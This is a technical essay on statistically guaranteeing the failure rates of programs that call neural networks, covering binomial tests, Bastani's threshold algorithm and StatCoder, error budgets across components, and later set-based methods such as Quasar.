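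None of these single-rate intervals accounts for related questions. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Sixty questions about six passages can therefore provide little more information than six unrelated questions. In the simulations with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave the right coverage at every sample size.

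### Very rare failures

A guarantee takes few labels at ε = 0.05, but three million at one in a million. If each label took ten seconds, that would be about four years of full-time work for one person. Software engineers faced this problem long before anyone put neural networks into programs, because aircraft and similar systems are required to have much lower failure rates. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this is reasonable, since it still leaves about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

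Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated the testing time for an even stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, or about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once cuts the expected wait for one failure to 114 years. Distinguishing the system from one ten times worse, with a 5% risk of rejecting the good one and a 1% risk of accepting the bad one, requires three failures, which would take 342 years with the same 10,000 copies.

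Butler and Finelli found one exception, which is systems that receive few inputs. The requirement limits failures per hour, but testing measures failures per input, so a system that handles few inputs per hour can meet the requirement with a higher failure rate on each. If every test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, one that receives an input a day needs 1.3 years, and one that receives an input a month needs 16 days. Butler and Finelli warn that slow systems usually take longer over each input, and that someone also has to check whether each answer is right. For a program that calls a neural network, checking is probably the harder part, because it requires paying for labels.

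A Bayesian analysis doesn't remove the limit. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts from complete ignorance and sees no failure in t hours should give the program an even chance of running another t hours without one. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing. A strong prior shortens the test, but the confidence then comes mostly from the prior. In one of their examples, the requirement is a median time to failure of a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, so the observer essentially has to believe the program meets the requirement before the test begins.

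Another possible way to reduce testing is to build several versions of a program and have them vote. If three versions each fail independently once in 10,000 hours, two will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. Each version is then far easier to test than the whole system. But we also need evidence that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli recount that John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the others are more likely to fail too. I would guess the same is true of neural networks trained on similar data, though the argument requires only that some photographs are harder than others.

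According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Ashmore (2014) is more hopeful in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He argues that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that standards are therefore unlikely to require measurement. Developers who only follow the standard may then miss chances to reduce risk where measurement is possible.

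## Setting a confidence threshold from labelled data

The exact binomial test is valid if the programmer finishes the program before looking at the test cases. Bastani's algorithm doesn't meet this condition, because it uses the test cases to choose the threshold. In general, testing a program on the cases used to build it can't guarantee its failure rate on new cases. For example, a program could store the labelled sample and accept an image only if it matches a stored image of a person. It would miss nobody in the sample, so it would pass the test however large the sample was, but it would miss nearly everyone in new images.

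One safe remedy is to split the cases, set the threshold on one part and test it on the other. But this leaves less data for each step, and the threshold may fail the test. Bastani's algorithm can use all the cases to set the threshold, without a separate test, because thresholds can be ordered from low to high.

### One critical value

If the people counter misses someone at a threshold of 0.3, it also misses them at 0.4 and at 0.5. Raising the threshold therefore never lowers the miss rate, so there is a single critical value below which thresholds are safe and above which they are unsafe because the miss rate exceeds ε.

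The algorithm fails only if it chooses a threshold that is too strict, which happens only when too few images of people in the sample score below the critical value. We can limit the probability of drawing such a sample without knowing the critical value. This argument doesn't work for the program that memorizes its sample, because each sample produces a program that misses different people, so no single kind of unlucky sample accounts for all the failures.

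### The algorithm step by step

Bastani works with one minus the confidence score. Call this number the doubt, z. The counter accepts an image if its doubt is at most c, the value that fills the hole. To find c, the algorithm does the following:

1. It takes the n relevant examples from the labelled sample. For a conditional guarantee, these are the images that contain a person.
2. It computes the doubt of each one and sorts them from largest to smallest.
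3. It finds k, the largest number of failures that the exact binomial test allows in n cases.
4. It sets c to the (k + 1)th largest doubt, plus a small margin.

The k images with the largest doubts may fall on the wrong side of the threshold, and all the others fall on the right side.

Suppose ε = δ = 0.05 and the sample has 93 images of people, so k = 1. If the three lowest confidence scores are 0.08, 0.31 and 0.44, the three largest doubts are 0.92, 0.69 and 0.56. The algorithm picks the second largest, 0.69, so the counter accepts every image that scores at least 0.31. It misses one person in the sample, whose image scored 0.08.

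| Images of people | Errors allowed (k) | Doubt that sets the threshold | Average miss rate on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | Largest | 1.7% |
| 93 | 1 | 2nd largest | 2.1% |
| 124 | 2 | 3rd largest | 2.4% |
| 153 | 3 | 4th largest | 2.6% |
| 181 | 4 | 5th largest | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 39th largest | 3.9% |

The last column is (k + 1)/(n + 1), ignoring the margin and assuming that no two doubts are equal. A new image is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, and the counter misses it if it is in the top k + 1.

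Under an implication guarantee, images without people are still included in the total, but the counter can't fail on them, so they go to the bottom of the ranking. If only ten of 1,000 images contain a person and 38 errors are permitted, the counter can fail on all ten, and the algorithm may set a threshold that rejects everything.

### Why the threshold is safe

Call a threshold t on the doubt safe if Pr [ z > t ] ≤ ε, and let t₀ be the smallest safe threshold. It depends on the distribution of images, not on the sample. Every threshold below t₀ misses more than a fraction ε of people. As the threshold rises toward t₀, the fraction missed approaches Pr [ z ≥ t₀ ], so Pr [ z ≥ t₀ ] is at least ε.

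Now suppose the algorithm chooses an unsafe threshold c:

1. Since c is unsafe, it is below t₀.
2. The (k + 1)th largest doubt in the sample is no greater than c, so it is also below t₀. At most k examples therefore have a doubt of t₀ or more.
3. Each example independently has a doubt of t₀ or more with probability at least ε. By the same calculation as in the exact test, the chance that at most k of the n examples do is at most δ.

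So the algorithm chooses an unsafe threshold with probability at most δ.

Bastani's theorem is correct as stated, but his proof, in Appendix B.2 of his paper, needs two repairs. First, he writes that the number of examples beyond the chosen threshold (before the margin) is at least k, when it should be at most k. A few lines later he expands "at least k" as a sum from 0 to k, and this second error cancels the first. Second, he counts the doubts above t₀ minus the margin and treats this count as binomial, but he also allows the margin to depend on the sample. The cut-off then depends on the data, so the examples are no longer independent trials. Counting the doubts at or above t₀ fixes this, because t₀ doesn't depend on the sample. The people counter doesn't need the margin, since t₀ is itself a safe threshold.

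The proof also allows the user to make the threshold more lenient afterwards by any amount, for example by rounding it in that direction. The user would need a new argument to make it stricter to reduce false alarms, or to try several values of ε and keep the one that gives the nicest program.

### What allowing errors gains

Bastani started from a 1991 bound by David Haussler and colleagues, which requires a threshold with no errors on the sample. In the example with 93 images, the counter would have to accept every image that scores at least 0.08, which probably includes many empty ones. One mislabelled image could have the same effect, because if someone labels an empty street as containing a person, its score may set the threshold for the whole program.

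More data makes the zero-error rule worse. Its threshold is the largest doubt in the sample, and each new example can only push that up. With 1,000 images of people, the counter misses 0.1% of people on average, when the user was willing to accept 5%, and the price of this unrequested caution is extra false alarms. The user would get a stricter threshold, on average, by throwing away 941 of the labels. If the algorithm may make errors, the permitted share k/n approaches ε as the sample grows, from 0 in 59 to 38 in 1,000 and about 460 in 10,000. (Bastani's programs abstained far more often under the zero-error rule.)

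Allowing errors also makes the true miss rate more predictable. With 59 images, the threshold depends entirely on the most difficult one, and in nine samples out of ten the true miss rate lies between 0.1% and 5%. With 1,000 images and 38 allowed errors, it lies between 2.9% and 5% equally often.

### The same calculation in reactor safety

Bastani's bound, which he calls novel, uses a much older calculation. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) traces this calculation to Samuel Wilks, who in 1941 used sorted observations to set tolerance limits. An upper tolerance limit is a value chosen so that, with a stated confidence, at least a stated share of a population lies below it. Bastani's threshold is an upper tolerance limit for the doubts of images that contain people.

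According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the German nuclear safety institute GRS brought Wilks's formula into nuclear engineering in the early 1990s. Engineers run a reactor simulation many times with randomly drawn inputs to find, for example, a temperature that 95% of possible runs stay below. They can use the highest temperature from 59 runs, or the second highest from 93, with 95% confidence.

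Reactor engineers also found the zero-error version too crude. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) objects that the maximum can differ considerably from one set of runs to the next. In *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, Hallee and Metzroth (2017) measured the overestimate on a standard normal distribution, whose 95th percentile is 1.645. The limit from 59 runs averaged 2.313, or 41% too high. It was 21% too high with 153 runs and 19% with 181. They recommended 153 runs because adding more improved the limit only slightly.

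Park, Matni, Bastani and colleagues had already applied the bound to neural networks in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020). They used it for classifiers that return a set of labels instead of one. The set contains every label whose score passes a threshold, and an error is a set without the true label. They note that their theorem can be shown, with some work, to be equivalent to one that Vladimir Vovk published in 2013 on conformal prediction. Bastani's main addition in 2021 was to use the bound inside programs.

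Park and colleagues compared the binomial sum with the usual bound from learning theory, which uses the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of models is. A single threshold has a VC dimension of 1, the lowest useful value. Even so, at ε = δ = 0.05, their formula for the VC bound requires about 5,900 examples before any threshold can qualify, compared with 59 for the binomial sum. In their experiment on 20,000 ImageNet photographs, with ε = 1% and δ = 0.001%, no threshold qualified under the VC bound, whereas a threshold can qualify under the binomial sum with up to about 140 errors.

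### Components that abstain

For a component that may return "unknown", the requirement is that *a wrong prediction is withheld*. The same algorithm applies, but an error is now a wrong prediction that gets through. The algorithm sorts the wrong predictions in the sample by confidence, highest first, and lets the top k through. The component then answers only when its confidence is strictly above that of the (k + 1)th. If the code answers whenever the confidence is at least the threshold, the threshold must be slightly above the (k + 1)th score, or that wrong prediction gets through too. If the sample has k or fewer wrong predictions, the component can always answer.

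Bastani's paper confusingly states the same requirement in two opposite directions. Definition 3.1 requires that if a property holds, the test on the score passes. This suits the people counter, where the property is "there is a person" and passing means acceptance. The sentence below the definition reverses the implication, so that if the test passes, the property holds. For his abstaining components, Bastani writes the property as "the prediction is right", and passing means answering. He wants such a component to be right whenever it answers, which matches the sentence below the definition. The definition itself requires the component to answer whenever it is right, which limits needless abstentions but allows any number of wrong answers. The definition and the theorem apply without changes if the property is instead "the prediction is wrong" and passing means withholding the answer.

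This guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all inputs. The same proof doesn't work for the error rate among answered inputs, which can rise as the threshold gets stricter, so there may be no single critical value. *Learn then Test* (2021) notes a related complication, that only examples passing the threshold count towards this error rate, so the relevant sample changes with it.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* uses a binary search to choose the threshold, testing one candidate at each step. With 5,000 examples the search takes 13 steps, and each test is allowed a failure probability of δ/13. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network that was right 93.5% of the time could answer 78% of images with an error rate of at most 1%, at 99.9% confidence. Its error rate was 0.92% on the images it answered from a set held back for checking. The proof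 has a gap because it treats each threshold as chosen in advance, although each step depends on the result of the one before. A cautious user would divide δ by the number of thresholds the search could have reached, which loosens the bound only slightly.

### What the confidence score has to do

The scores don't have to be true probabilities, because the proof uses them only to order the examples, and it works for any order. If every score is squared, the algorithm chooses the square of the old threshold and the program behaves the same way. The scoring rule only has to be fixed before the algorithm receives the labelled sample.

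A poor score makes the program less useful, though. Suppose a component is wrong on 100 of 1,000 labelled inputs. At ε = δ = 0.05, the program may return 38 of those wrong answers and must withhold the other 62. If every wrong answer scores below every right one, it withholds only those 62 and abstains on 6.2% of inputs. If the scores are random, withholding 62% of the wrong answers means withholding about 62% of the right ones too. The program then abstains ten times as often for the same guarantee, and the answers it returns are no more accurate than if it had never abstained.

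Real scores fall between these extremes, and the choice of score can greatly affect the error rate. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* compared two scores for the same classifiers. The first was the network's highest output, and the second was based on how much that output varied over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off. The two did about equally well on small photographs. On ImageNet, when the classifier answered 60% of the inputs, its error rate was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second.

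Calibration, which adjusts scores to match real success rates, can still help because, with several labels, it can change the order of scores between images. Park and colleagues give an example in which one image has scores of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3 for three labels, and another has 3/4, 1/4 and 0. Flattening the scores strongly leaves the first image unchanged and moves the second towards 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The second image's second label then ranks above every label of the first image instead of below them. In their ImageNet experiment, calibrating first noticeably reduced the size of the largest label sets. They fitted the adjustment on separate data, which kept the guarantee intact.

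### Several holes

If a sketch has m holes, limiting each threshold's chance of being unsafe to δ/m keeps the chance that any of them is unsafe at or below δ. The thresholds can be chosen from the same sample because the union bound doesn't require independence. The warfarin program has two holes, and each threshold's chance of being unsafe is limited to 0.025.

Sharing δ among holes makes the requirements only slightly stricter. At ε = 0.05, one hole requires at least 59 relevant examples, two require 72 each, and ten require 104 each. With 1,000 examples per hole, the number of permitted errors falls from 38 for one hole to 32 for each of ten.

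A problem arises when one threshold depends on another. Bastani's algorithm fills the inner holes first, then runs the partly completed program on the same sample to fill the outer ones. In one of his programs, a fast network screens images for a slower, more accurate one. The fast network should forward every image that the slow one would accept, but that set of images depends on the slow network's threshold, which the algorithm has just set from the same data. The theorem requires independent draws from a fixed distribution. The relevant examples for the fast network's threshold no longer meet that requirement, and the union bound doesn't fix this.

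Bastani guards against the same problem elsewhere in the paper. When his synthesizer uses data to choose how much error each component may make, he sets the final thresholds on separate examples, because the guarantee holds only if the sketch doesn't depend on those examples. Using a separate part of the sample for each level of nested holes would solve the problem here too, but it would require more labels. The warfarin program doesn't need this, because both of its thresholds apply directly to the scores of a forest trained on other patients.

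## From component error to whole-program error

The method so far limits errors separately for each threshold, but the user cares about the answer the whole program returns. That answer can depend on many predictions, and a mistake in any of them may make it wrong. The people counter had only one component and one threshold, so it was enough to divide ε by the length of the longest list. When a program has several components, ε also has to be divided among them.

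### Counting the calls

Bastani works through a program that takes one image, k, of a handwritten digit and a list, L, of up to three more. It adds up the digits in the list that are at least as large as k:

```
values = [read_approximately(image) for image in L]
answer = sum of each v in values where compare(read_exactly(k) ≤ v)
```

Three components can fail here. The first reads k and has to get the digit exactly right. The second reads the images in the list and may be off by a small amount. The third is ordinary code that compares two values, but it can still go wrong because one of its inputs is approximate. If any of the three returns "unknown", the whole program does too. The program therefore gives a wrong answer only if some component makes a mistake that passes its threshold.

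To count the calls, the algorithm unrolls the program, which means replacing each loop with as many copies of its body as the longest list requires. With three images in the list, the unrolled program reads list images three times and makes three comparisons. It also reads k three times, because it evaluates the whole condition again for every element. That makes nine calls. If ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the failure rates that the three components may have on each call, the requirement is

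3ε₁ + 3ε₂ + 3ε₃ ≤ ε

In general, the algorithm multiplies each component's rate by its number of calls, and the total must not exceed ε. With ε = 0.05 and an equal split, each call gets 0.05/9, or about 0.0056. (Bastani's paper prints 1/9 for each, apparently having dropped the factor ε.)

Showing that an error rate is this low takes a lot of labelled data. If the three thresholds share δ = 0.05 equally, each component needs 735 labelled examples even if it makes no errors on them, compared with 59 for a single component that the program calls once. Sharing δ among all nine calls would raise the figure to 933, but the proof doesn't require this, just as it didn't for the people counter. For lists of up to 100 images, the program makes up to 300 calls, and each component needs about 24,600 error-free examples.

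The program reads the same image k three times with the same network, so the three readings are either all correct or all wrong. If the program read k once, before the loop, seven calls would share the error budget, and an equal share would rise to 0.0071.

### Correlated errors

The requirement is the union bound again, and it holds however the errors are related. Suppose we run the program on many inputs and count the component failures in each run. The average number of failures per run equals the sum of the failure rates of all the calls, because averages add even when failures tend to coincide. Every run with a failure adds at least one to the count, so the share of such runs can't exceed the average. For example, if the rates sum to 5%, at most 5% of runs contain a failure.

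The rates still have to be right for the inputs each component receives. For example, the comparison receives pairs of readings from the other two components, so its labelled sample has to consist of such pairs.

Because the bound allows any correlation between errors, it can be loose, though it is very loose only when the correlation is strong. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) describes the bound as conservative when errors are positively correlated, and finds such correlation between the steps of language-model pipelines, which share inputs and internal representations. In the digit program, if all nine calls always failed together, the program would fail on 0.56% of inputs, a ninth of the limit. If they failed independently, it would fail on 4.9%, close to the limit.

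The looseness also has more ordinary causes. Many component errors don't affect the answer, such as misreading a 2 as a 3 when the program is looking for the largest digit in a list that contains a 9. When a list has only one image, the program makes only a third of the calls that the budget allows for. The threshold algorithm also lets through fewer errors than its allotted rate permits, in case the sample is misleading.

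### Numerical tolerances

The component that reads the list may be slightly off, so the algorithm also has to work out how these errors add up. The user sets a tolerance e for the final answer, in this example e = 6. If each reading is within e₂ of the truth, the sum of three readings is within 3e₂, so the algorithm sets e₂ to 2. Errors also add up when the program subtracts two values, since one may be too high and the other too low, and when it computes the distance between two detected objects from their positions. If several components have tolerances, the algorithm divides e among them the same way it divides ε. In Bastani's experiments, the tolerance had the second-largest effect on the results, after ε.

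A comparison can't have a tolerance of this kind, because a small error can reverse its result. If k is 8 and the network reads a 9 in the list as 7, the reading is within the tolerance of 2, but the sum leaves out the 9 entirely. The comparison therefore gets its own share of ε.

### Lists of unknown length

Unrolling requires a maximum list length, N. If nobody knows one, Bastani suggests estimating it from data. The threshold algorithm can find an N that lists exceed on at most a fraction ε/2 of inputs, with the list's length taking the place of the doubt. The components then share the other ε/2. This halves the rate for each call and so roughly doubles the number of examples each component needs. (Measuring the length of an input list at least requires no labels.)

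A program that may abstain does not need to reserve part of ε for lists longer than N. It can check the length of its list before it starts and return "unknown" if the list is too long. Long lists then count as abstentions instead of failures, which leaves all of ε for the components.

### How StatCoder divides the budget

An equal split wastes part of ε if one component hardly ever fails and another fails often. Bastani's synthesizer, StatCoder, therefore searches for a better division. It works in three steps:

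1. It finds a program that gives the right answers on a few examples when every component returns the true label. It uses a standard search that tries programs of increasing depth.
2. It tries different divisions of ε, and of e where there is a choice. For each one, it sets the thresholds on half of the labelled data and measures how often the program answers. It keeps the division with the most answers.
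3. It sets the thresholds again on the other half, which the search hasn't touched.

In his experiments, each component gets a weight of 1, 3 or 5. The program above has three components, so there are 25 different ways to divide the 5%. Weights of 1, 3 and 5, for example, allot rates of 0.19%, 0.56% and 0.93% per call, and three calls at each rate again add up to 5%. A poor choice of weights can make the program answer less often, but the guarantee still holds because every division in the search satisfies the requirement.

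### Results on handwritten digits

Bastani tested StatCoder on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The five tasks were to add up a list, find its largest digit, add up the digits no greater than k, count those digits, and find the largest of the first k digits. He ran each task in four settings, for 20 programs in all. In the first setting, the programs read digits as exact integers, using the network that is 99.2% accurate. The second also allows approximate readings. The third adds a network that detects flipped images with 99.6% accuracy. The fourth uses a smaller digit network that is four times faster but 98.5% accurate.

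Lists had at most three images, ε and δ were both 0.05, and the tolerance was 6. StatCoder used 2,500 images to choose how to divide ε and another 2,500 to set the thresholds, and Bastani tested the programs on the remaining 5,000. He compared StatCoder with a version that always splits ε equally and with one that uses the zero-error rule.

| Setting | Abstentions, StatCoder | Abstentions, equal split | Abstentions, zero-error rule | Failures, StatCoder |
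|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact integers | 0.0% | 1.0% | 19.2% | 1.0% |
| Approximate readings | 0.0% | 40.1% | 43.5% | 0.2% |
| Flipped images | 2.9% | 5.0% | 25.0% | 0.7% |
| Fast network | 3.6% | 7.6% | 78.4% | 1.3% |
| All 20 programs | 1.6% | 13.4% | 41.5% | 0.8% |

How often the program abstains depends on how many errors its component makes compared with how many are allowed. Adding up a list of exact integers takes one component and three calls, so each call is allowed an error rate of 1.67%. On 2,500 images, the threshold algorithm can then let through about 30 errors. A network with 99.2% accuracy makes about 20, so the algorithm doesn't have to withhold any outputs and the program never abstains. The fast network makes about 37, so the algorithm has to withhold some of them, and the program abstains on 3.3% of lists. Under the zero-error rule, the algorithm has to withhold every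 mistake a network makes on the sample, including its most confident one. The program then abstains on 17.7% of lists with the accurate network and on 70.6% with the fast one.

Adding a second component reduces the number of errors each one is allowed. When the program adds up only the digits no greater than k, the component that reads k and the component that reads the list share ε, and an equal split allows each about 11 errors. The accurate network's 20 errors now exceed that limit, so the program abstains on 2.2% of inputs. The search reduced this to 0.1%.

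Bastani reports that the search cut abstentions by a factor of eight on average. But most of that reduction comes from two programs in the approximate setting, which abstained on every input with an equal split and on none after the search. Both compare approximate values with k, so the comparison probably needed more than an equal share. For the other 18 programs, the search cut abstentions from 3.8% to 1.8%. One program abstained less with the equal split (4.6% against 6.3%). Bastani attributes this to chance, since StatCoder chose the division on one half of the data and set the thresholds on the other.

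No program failed on more than 2.6% of inputs, against a limit of 5%. This is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding, because many of the programs would have met the limit without any thresholds. The result also provides little evidence about δ. Testing δ would require drawing many samples, setting new thresholds on each, and counting how often the failure rate exceeds 5%, but Bastani reports only one split of the data. His 20 programs are not 20 separate tests, because they share the same images and largely the same networks.

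### Results on photographs

The second, harder experiment used Faster R-CNN, an object detector, to find people and cars in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. A prediction counts as right only if it has the right number of objects and each one is close enough to its true position, so missing one person in a crowd makes the whole prediction wrong. The programs abstained very often under stricter settings, so Bastani raised both ε and δ to 0.2. He used 1,000 photographs to choose the division, 1,000 to set the thresholds and 1,503 for testing.

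| Task | Abstentions | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Count the people | 5.4% | 12.4% |
| Check whether there is a person | 5.4% | 12.4% |
| Find the distance from the centre to the nearest person | 14.9% | 2.3% |
| Count the people near the centre | 29.0% | 3.2% |
| Find people near a car | 90.1% | 0.3% |

If a program assigns all of ε to one detector call, the threshold algorithm can let through about 190 wrong predictions in 1,000. The first two programs still sometimes had to abstain, so the detector must have made more errors than they could let through. The programs that measure distances also have to compare them, and presumably each call gets a smaller share of ε. The program that looks for people near a car abstained as often as the counting program did under the zero-error rule.

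The search made no difference here. Bastani explains that each program had only one learned component, so there was little to divide. The identical results for counting people and checking for a person are odd, since miscounting three people as two should not change whether the program finds a person.

Both experiments used networks that were typical for 2021. A better detector would make fewer errors and so abstain less, with no change to the method.

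### Testing the whole program instead

A team with a finished program can skip dividing ε and instead run the program on complete labelled inputs, count the wrong final answers and use the exact binomial test. For the digit program that starts this section, 59 inputs without a failure are enough at ε = δ = 0.05. They contain at most 236 images, compared with the 735 that an equal split needs. The test also accounts for everything that the union bound ignores, such as errors that coincide, errors that leave the final answer correct and lists that are short. Images within a list may be related in any way, as long as the lists are independent.

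The saving in labels can disappear for other programs. For a people counter with lists of 100 images, dividing ε requires about 5,990 images of people. Testing the whole program requires 59 lists, which contain 5,900 images. End-to-end testing is then much less work only if the final answer is available without labelling each image, for example from a turnstile that counts the people who enter a building.

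The same idea works for setting thresholds. *PASC* (2026) applies it to language pipelines with several stages. If every stage has to keep its score below a common limit, the pipeline succeeds exactly when the largest score is below that limit. It is therefore enough to record the largest score for each labelled example and set a single limit on those scores.

For the people counter, this means taking the largest doubt among the images of people in each list. The algorithm then sorts lists instead of images and uses the full ε of 5% per list to set the threshold. For a program that may abstain, the corresponding number is the lowest confidence of any component during the run. Raising a common threshold can only remove answers, so the argument about a single critical value still applies. But the components' scores have to be comparable, and a confidence of 0.9 doesn't mean the same thing as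 a gap of 0.9 between two digits, so someone has to fix a common scale before using the labelled sample.

*PASC* criticizes equal splits for two reasons. They ignore how difficult each stage is, so easy stages are allowed more error than they need, and they don't use how the stages' errors are related. StatCoder's search addresses the first criticism but not the second.

Still, dividing ε has the big advantage that labels can be reused. A labelled image of a digit can help set the thresholds for any program that reads digits, so a new program doesn't need its own set of complete inputs with known answers. This matters for a tool like StatCoder, which writes a new program for each task. A team that uses one program for years gains less from reusable labels and will usually get a tighter bound from end-to-end testing.

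### Passing sets of values through the program

Both approaches so far use no information from an uncertain component. Suppose the digit reader can't determine whether an image shows a 3 or an 8. StatCoder's program returns "unknown", but the digit reader could return the set {3, 8} instead. If the program then adds 4, the result is {7, 12}. If the user only wants to know whether the total is at most 15, the answer is yes in either case.

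*Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Park and Bastani, 2024) develops this idea into a general method. Each component returns a set that contains the true value with high probability. The program then runs on these sets using abstract interpretation, an established technique for executing a program on descriptions of values instead of single values. If every component's set contains its true value, the final set contains the true output. Developers can set up each component separately and then combine them.

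The failure rates still have to add up to at most ε. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 13* (2024) gives an example with a language model that looks up passages of text to answer questions. Asked when the Chicago Cubs last won baseball's World Series before 2016, a model that sees only a passage mentioning their 1945 appearance wrongly answers 1945. With three passages, the system returns a set of answers, 1945, 1907, 1908 and 2014, which includes the right one, 1908. The passage search gets part of ε and the language model gets the rest. As in StatCoder, separate data determine the division, but the aim is now to make the final sets as small as possible.

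Sets can grow quickly. If a list has 20 images and each could show either of two digits, there are over a million possible lists. The program therefore needs compact descriptions such as intervals, which lose information. The set {7, 12} becomes the interval from 7 to 12, which includes four impossible whole numbers. Intervals also omit relationships between values. If x lies between 2 and 3, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, though it is always zero. When the whole program is available in advance, Ramalingam and colleagues reduce this problem by also calibrating sets at intermediate points. They tested the method on MNIST and COCO images and report sets of reasonable size that met the guarantee.

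### Quasar

*QUASAR* (Mell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines sets with end-to-end calibration. Quasar is a programming language for code that language models write to call other tools. The model writes in a subset of Python, and a compiler translates the code into Quasar.

One Quasar example answers the question "Is there an alcoholic drink in this image?" The program uses an object detector to find all the drinks and a second model to check whether each one contains alcohol. In the version with sets, the detector finds two definite drinks and two uncertain ones. Each uncertain drink may or may not belong on the list, so there are four possible lists. If the second model classifies one of the definite drinks as alcoholic with no uncertainty, the answer is yes for all four lists, so the final answer is certain. If a condition could be either true or false, Quasar runs both branches and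 combines their results.

Mell and colleagues first choose a threshold for each model on one set of data. Then they multiply all the thresholds by a single number, which they set by checking the final answers of whole programs on separate data. Because the second step sets only one number, they don't need a union bound and don't divide ε.

They tested this on two benchmarks, using programs written by GPT-5. One was 1,000 questions about everyday images from the GQA collection, and the other was AgentDojo, which has 93 tasks for an AI assistant. A program erred when its final set didn't contain the right answer, and the target error rate was 10%. Unlike Bastani, they repeated the experiment on 100 random splits of the data.

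| Benchmark | Average error | Standard deviation across splits | Answers with more than one possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 7.9% | 2.8 points | 58% |
| AgentDojo | 8.6% | 12.8 points | 84% |

The error rates meet the target on average but often exceed it on individual splits. If the GQA error rates are roughly normally distributed, more than a fifth of the splits exceeded 10%, though some of the spread comes from the limited number of test programs. The AgentDojo results vary much more, as expected with at most 93 programs to divide between calibration and testing. For each split, Mell and colleagues chose the smallest sets whose error on the calibration data was below 10%. That rule leaves no margin for an unrepresentative calibration sample, so it doesn't provide the confidence of 1 − δ that Bastani's thresholds have.

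The many uncertain answers have the same cause as StatCoder's abstentions. Without sets, about 27% of the GQA programs that ran gave a wrong answer, well above the 10% target, so many of the sets had to grow. An uncertain answer that narrows the choice to, say, two colours may still be useful, but a set that contains both "yes" and "no" is no better than "unknown". The 58% includes both cases. Mell and colleagues report only whether a set has more than one value, because the number of possible answers varies by question.

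The results also exclude programs that failed to compile or run, about 2% of the total on GQA and 17% on AgentDojo. On a third benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, each question comes with about 100 documents, and the models pass free text to one another. Quasar made these programs much faster, but Mell and colleagues left the sets for them to future work. Describing all the paragraphs a model might reasonably have written is much harder than listing the possible answers to a yes-or-no question.

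## Choosing among many candidate programs

The exact binomial test assumes one finished program. Suppose a synthesizer writes 1,000 programs, and a team runs all of them on the same 59 labelled cases, looking for one that makes no mistakes. Every program fails on 10% of inputs, twice the limit of 5%. Each has a 0.9⁵⁹, or about 0.2%, chance of passing. But if the programs fail independently, about two of the 1,000 pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. The team would then wrongly claim 95% confidence that a passing program meets the limit.

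Each test was sound, but the team picked the program because it did well on this sample, so its clean record is mostly luck. Thresholds avoid this problem only because they run in order from safe to unsafe, which programs in general do not.

### The price of each extra candidate

Let M be the number of candidates, and suppose the team fixes the list before looking at the sample. Call a candidate bad if its failure rate is above ε. A bad candidate gets through n cases without a failure with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, and there are at most M bad candidates. By the union bound, the chance that any of them gets through is at most M(1 − ε)ⁿ. The team therefore needs M(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, or

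n ≥ ln(M/δ) ÷ ln(1/(1 − ε))

With a million candidates and ε = δ = 0.05, this is 16.81 ÷ 0.0513, which rounds up to 328 cases. With probability at least 95%, every candidate that passes all of them is good, so the team can choose among those candidates for any reason, such as speed.

If candidates may make some errors, each takes the exact test with δ/M in place of δ:

| Candidates | Cases needed with no failures | Failures allowed in 1,000 cases |
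|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 194 | 24 |
| 1,000,000 | 328 | 17 |

The number of test cases needed grows slowly, with the logarithm of M, the number of candidate programs. Treating every program that fits in 100 bits as a candidate takes 1,410 cases, and including every text of 1,000 printable characters takes about 89,000.

M has to include every program the search could have returned. If a language model writes a dozen programs before it sees any of the sample, M is 12. If a search uses the sample to decide what to try next, M includes every program it might have reached, even if it tried only a dozen. The bound also counts near-duplicates as separate programs. If the 1,000 programs in the opening example were copies of one another, the chance of a false claim would still be 0.2%, the same as for one program.

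### Keeping some cases back

A team can also use one part of the sample to choose a program and test only that program on the rest. The test then needs 59 cases however many candidates there were, and the team doesn't have to list them.

Reserving 59 of 328 cases for the test leaves 269 for choosing among a million candidates. A program that fails on 5% of inputs passes 269 cases about once in a million, so even if every candidate were that bad, about one would reach the test. Splitting therefore needs about as many cases as the union bound here. It needs fewer than the union bound when there are more candidates, or when a few dozen cases are enough to find a good one. However, the chosen program may fail the test, and a second attempt on the same cases needs a correction. One compromise is to test ten finalists, which raises the number of test cases from 59 to 104.

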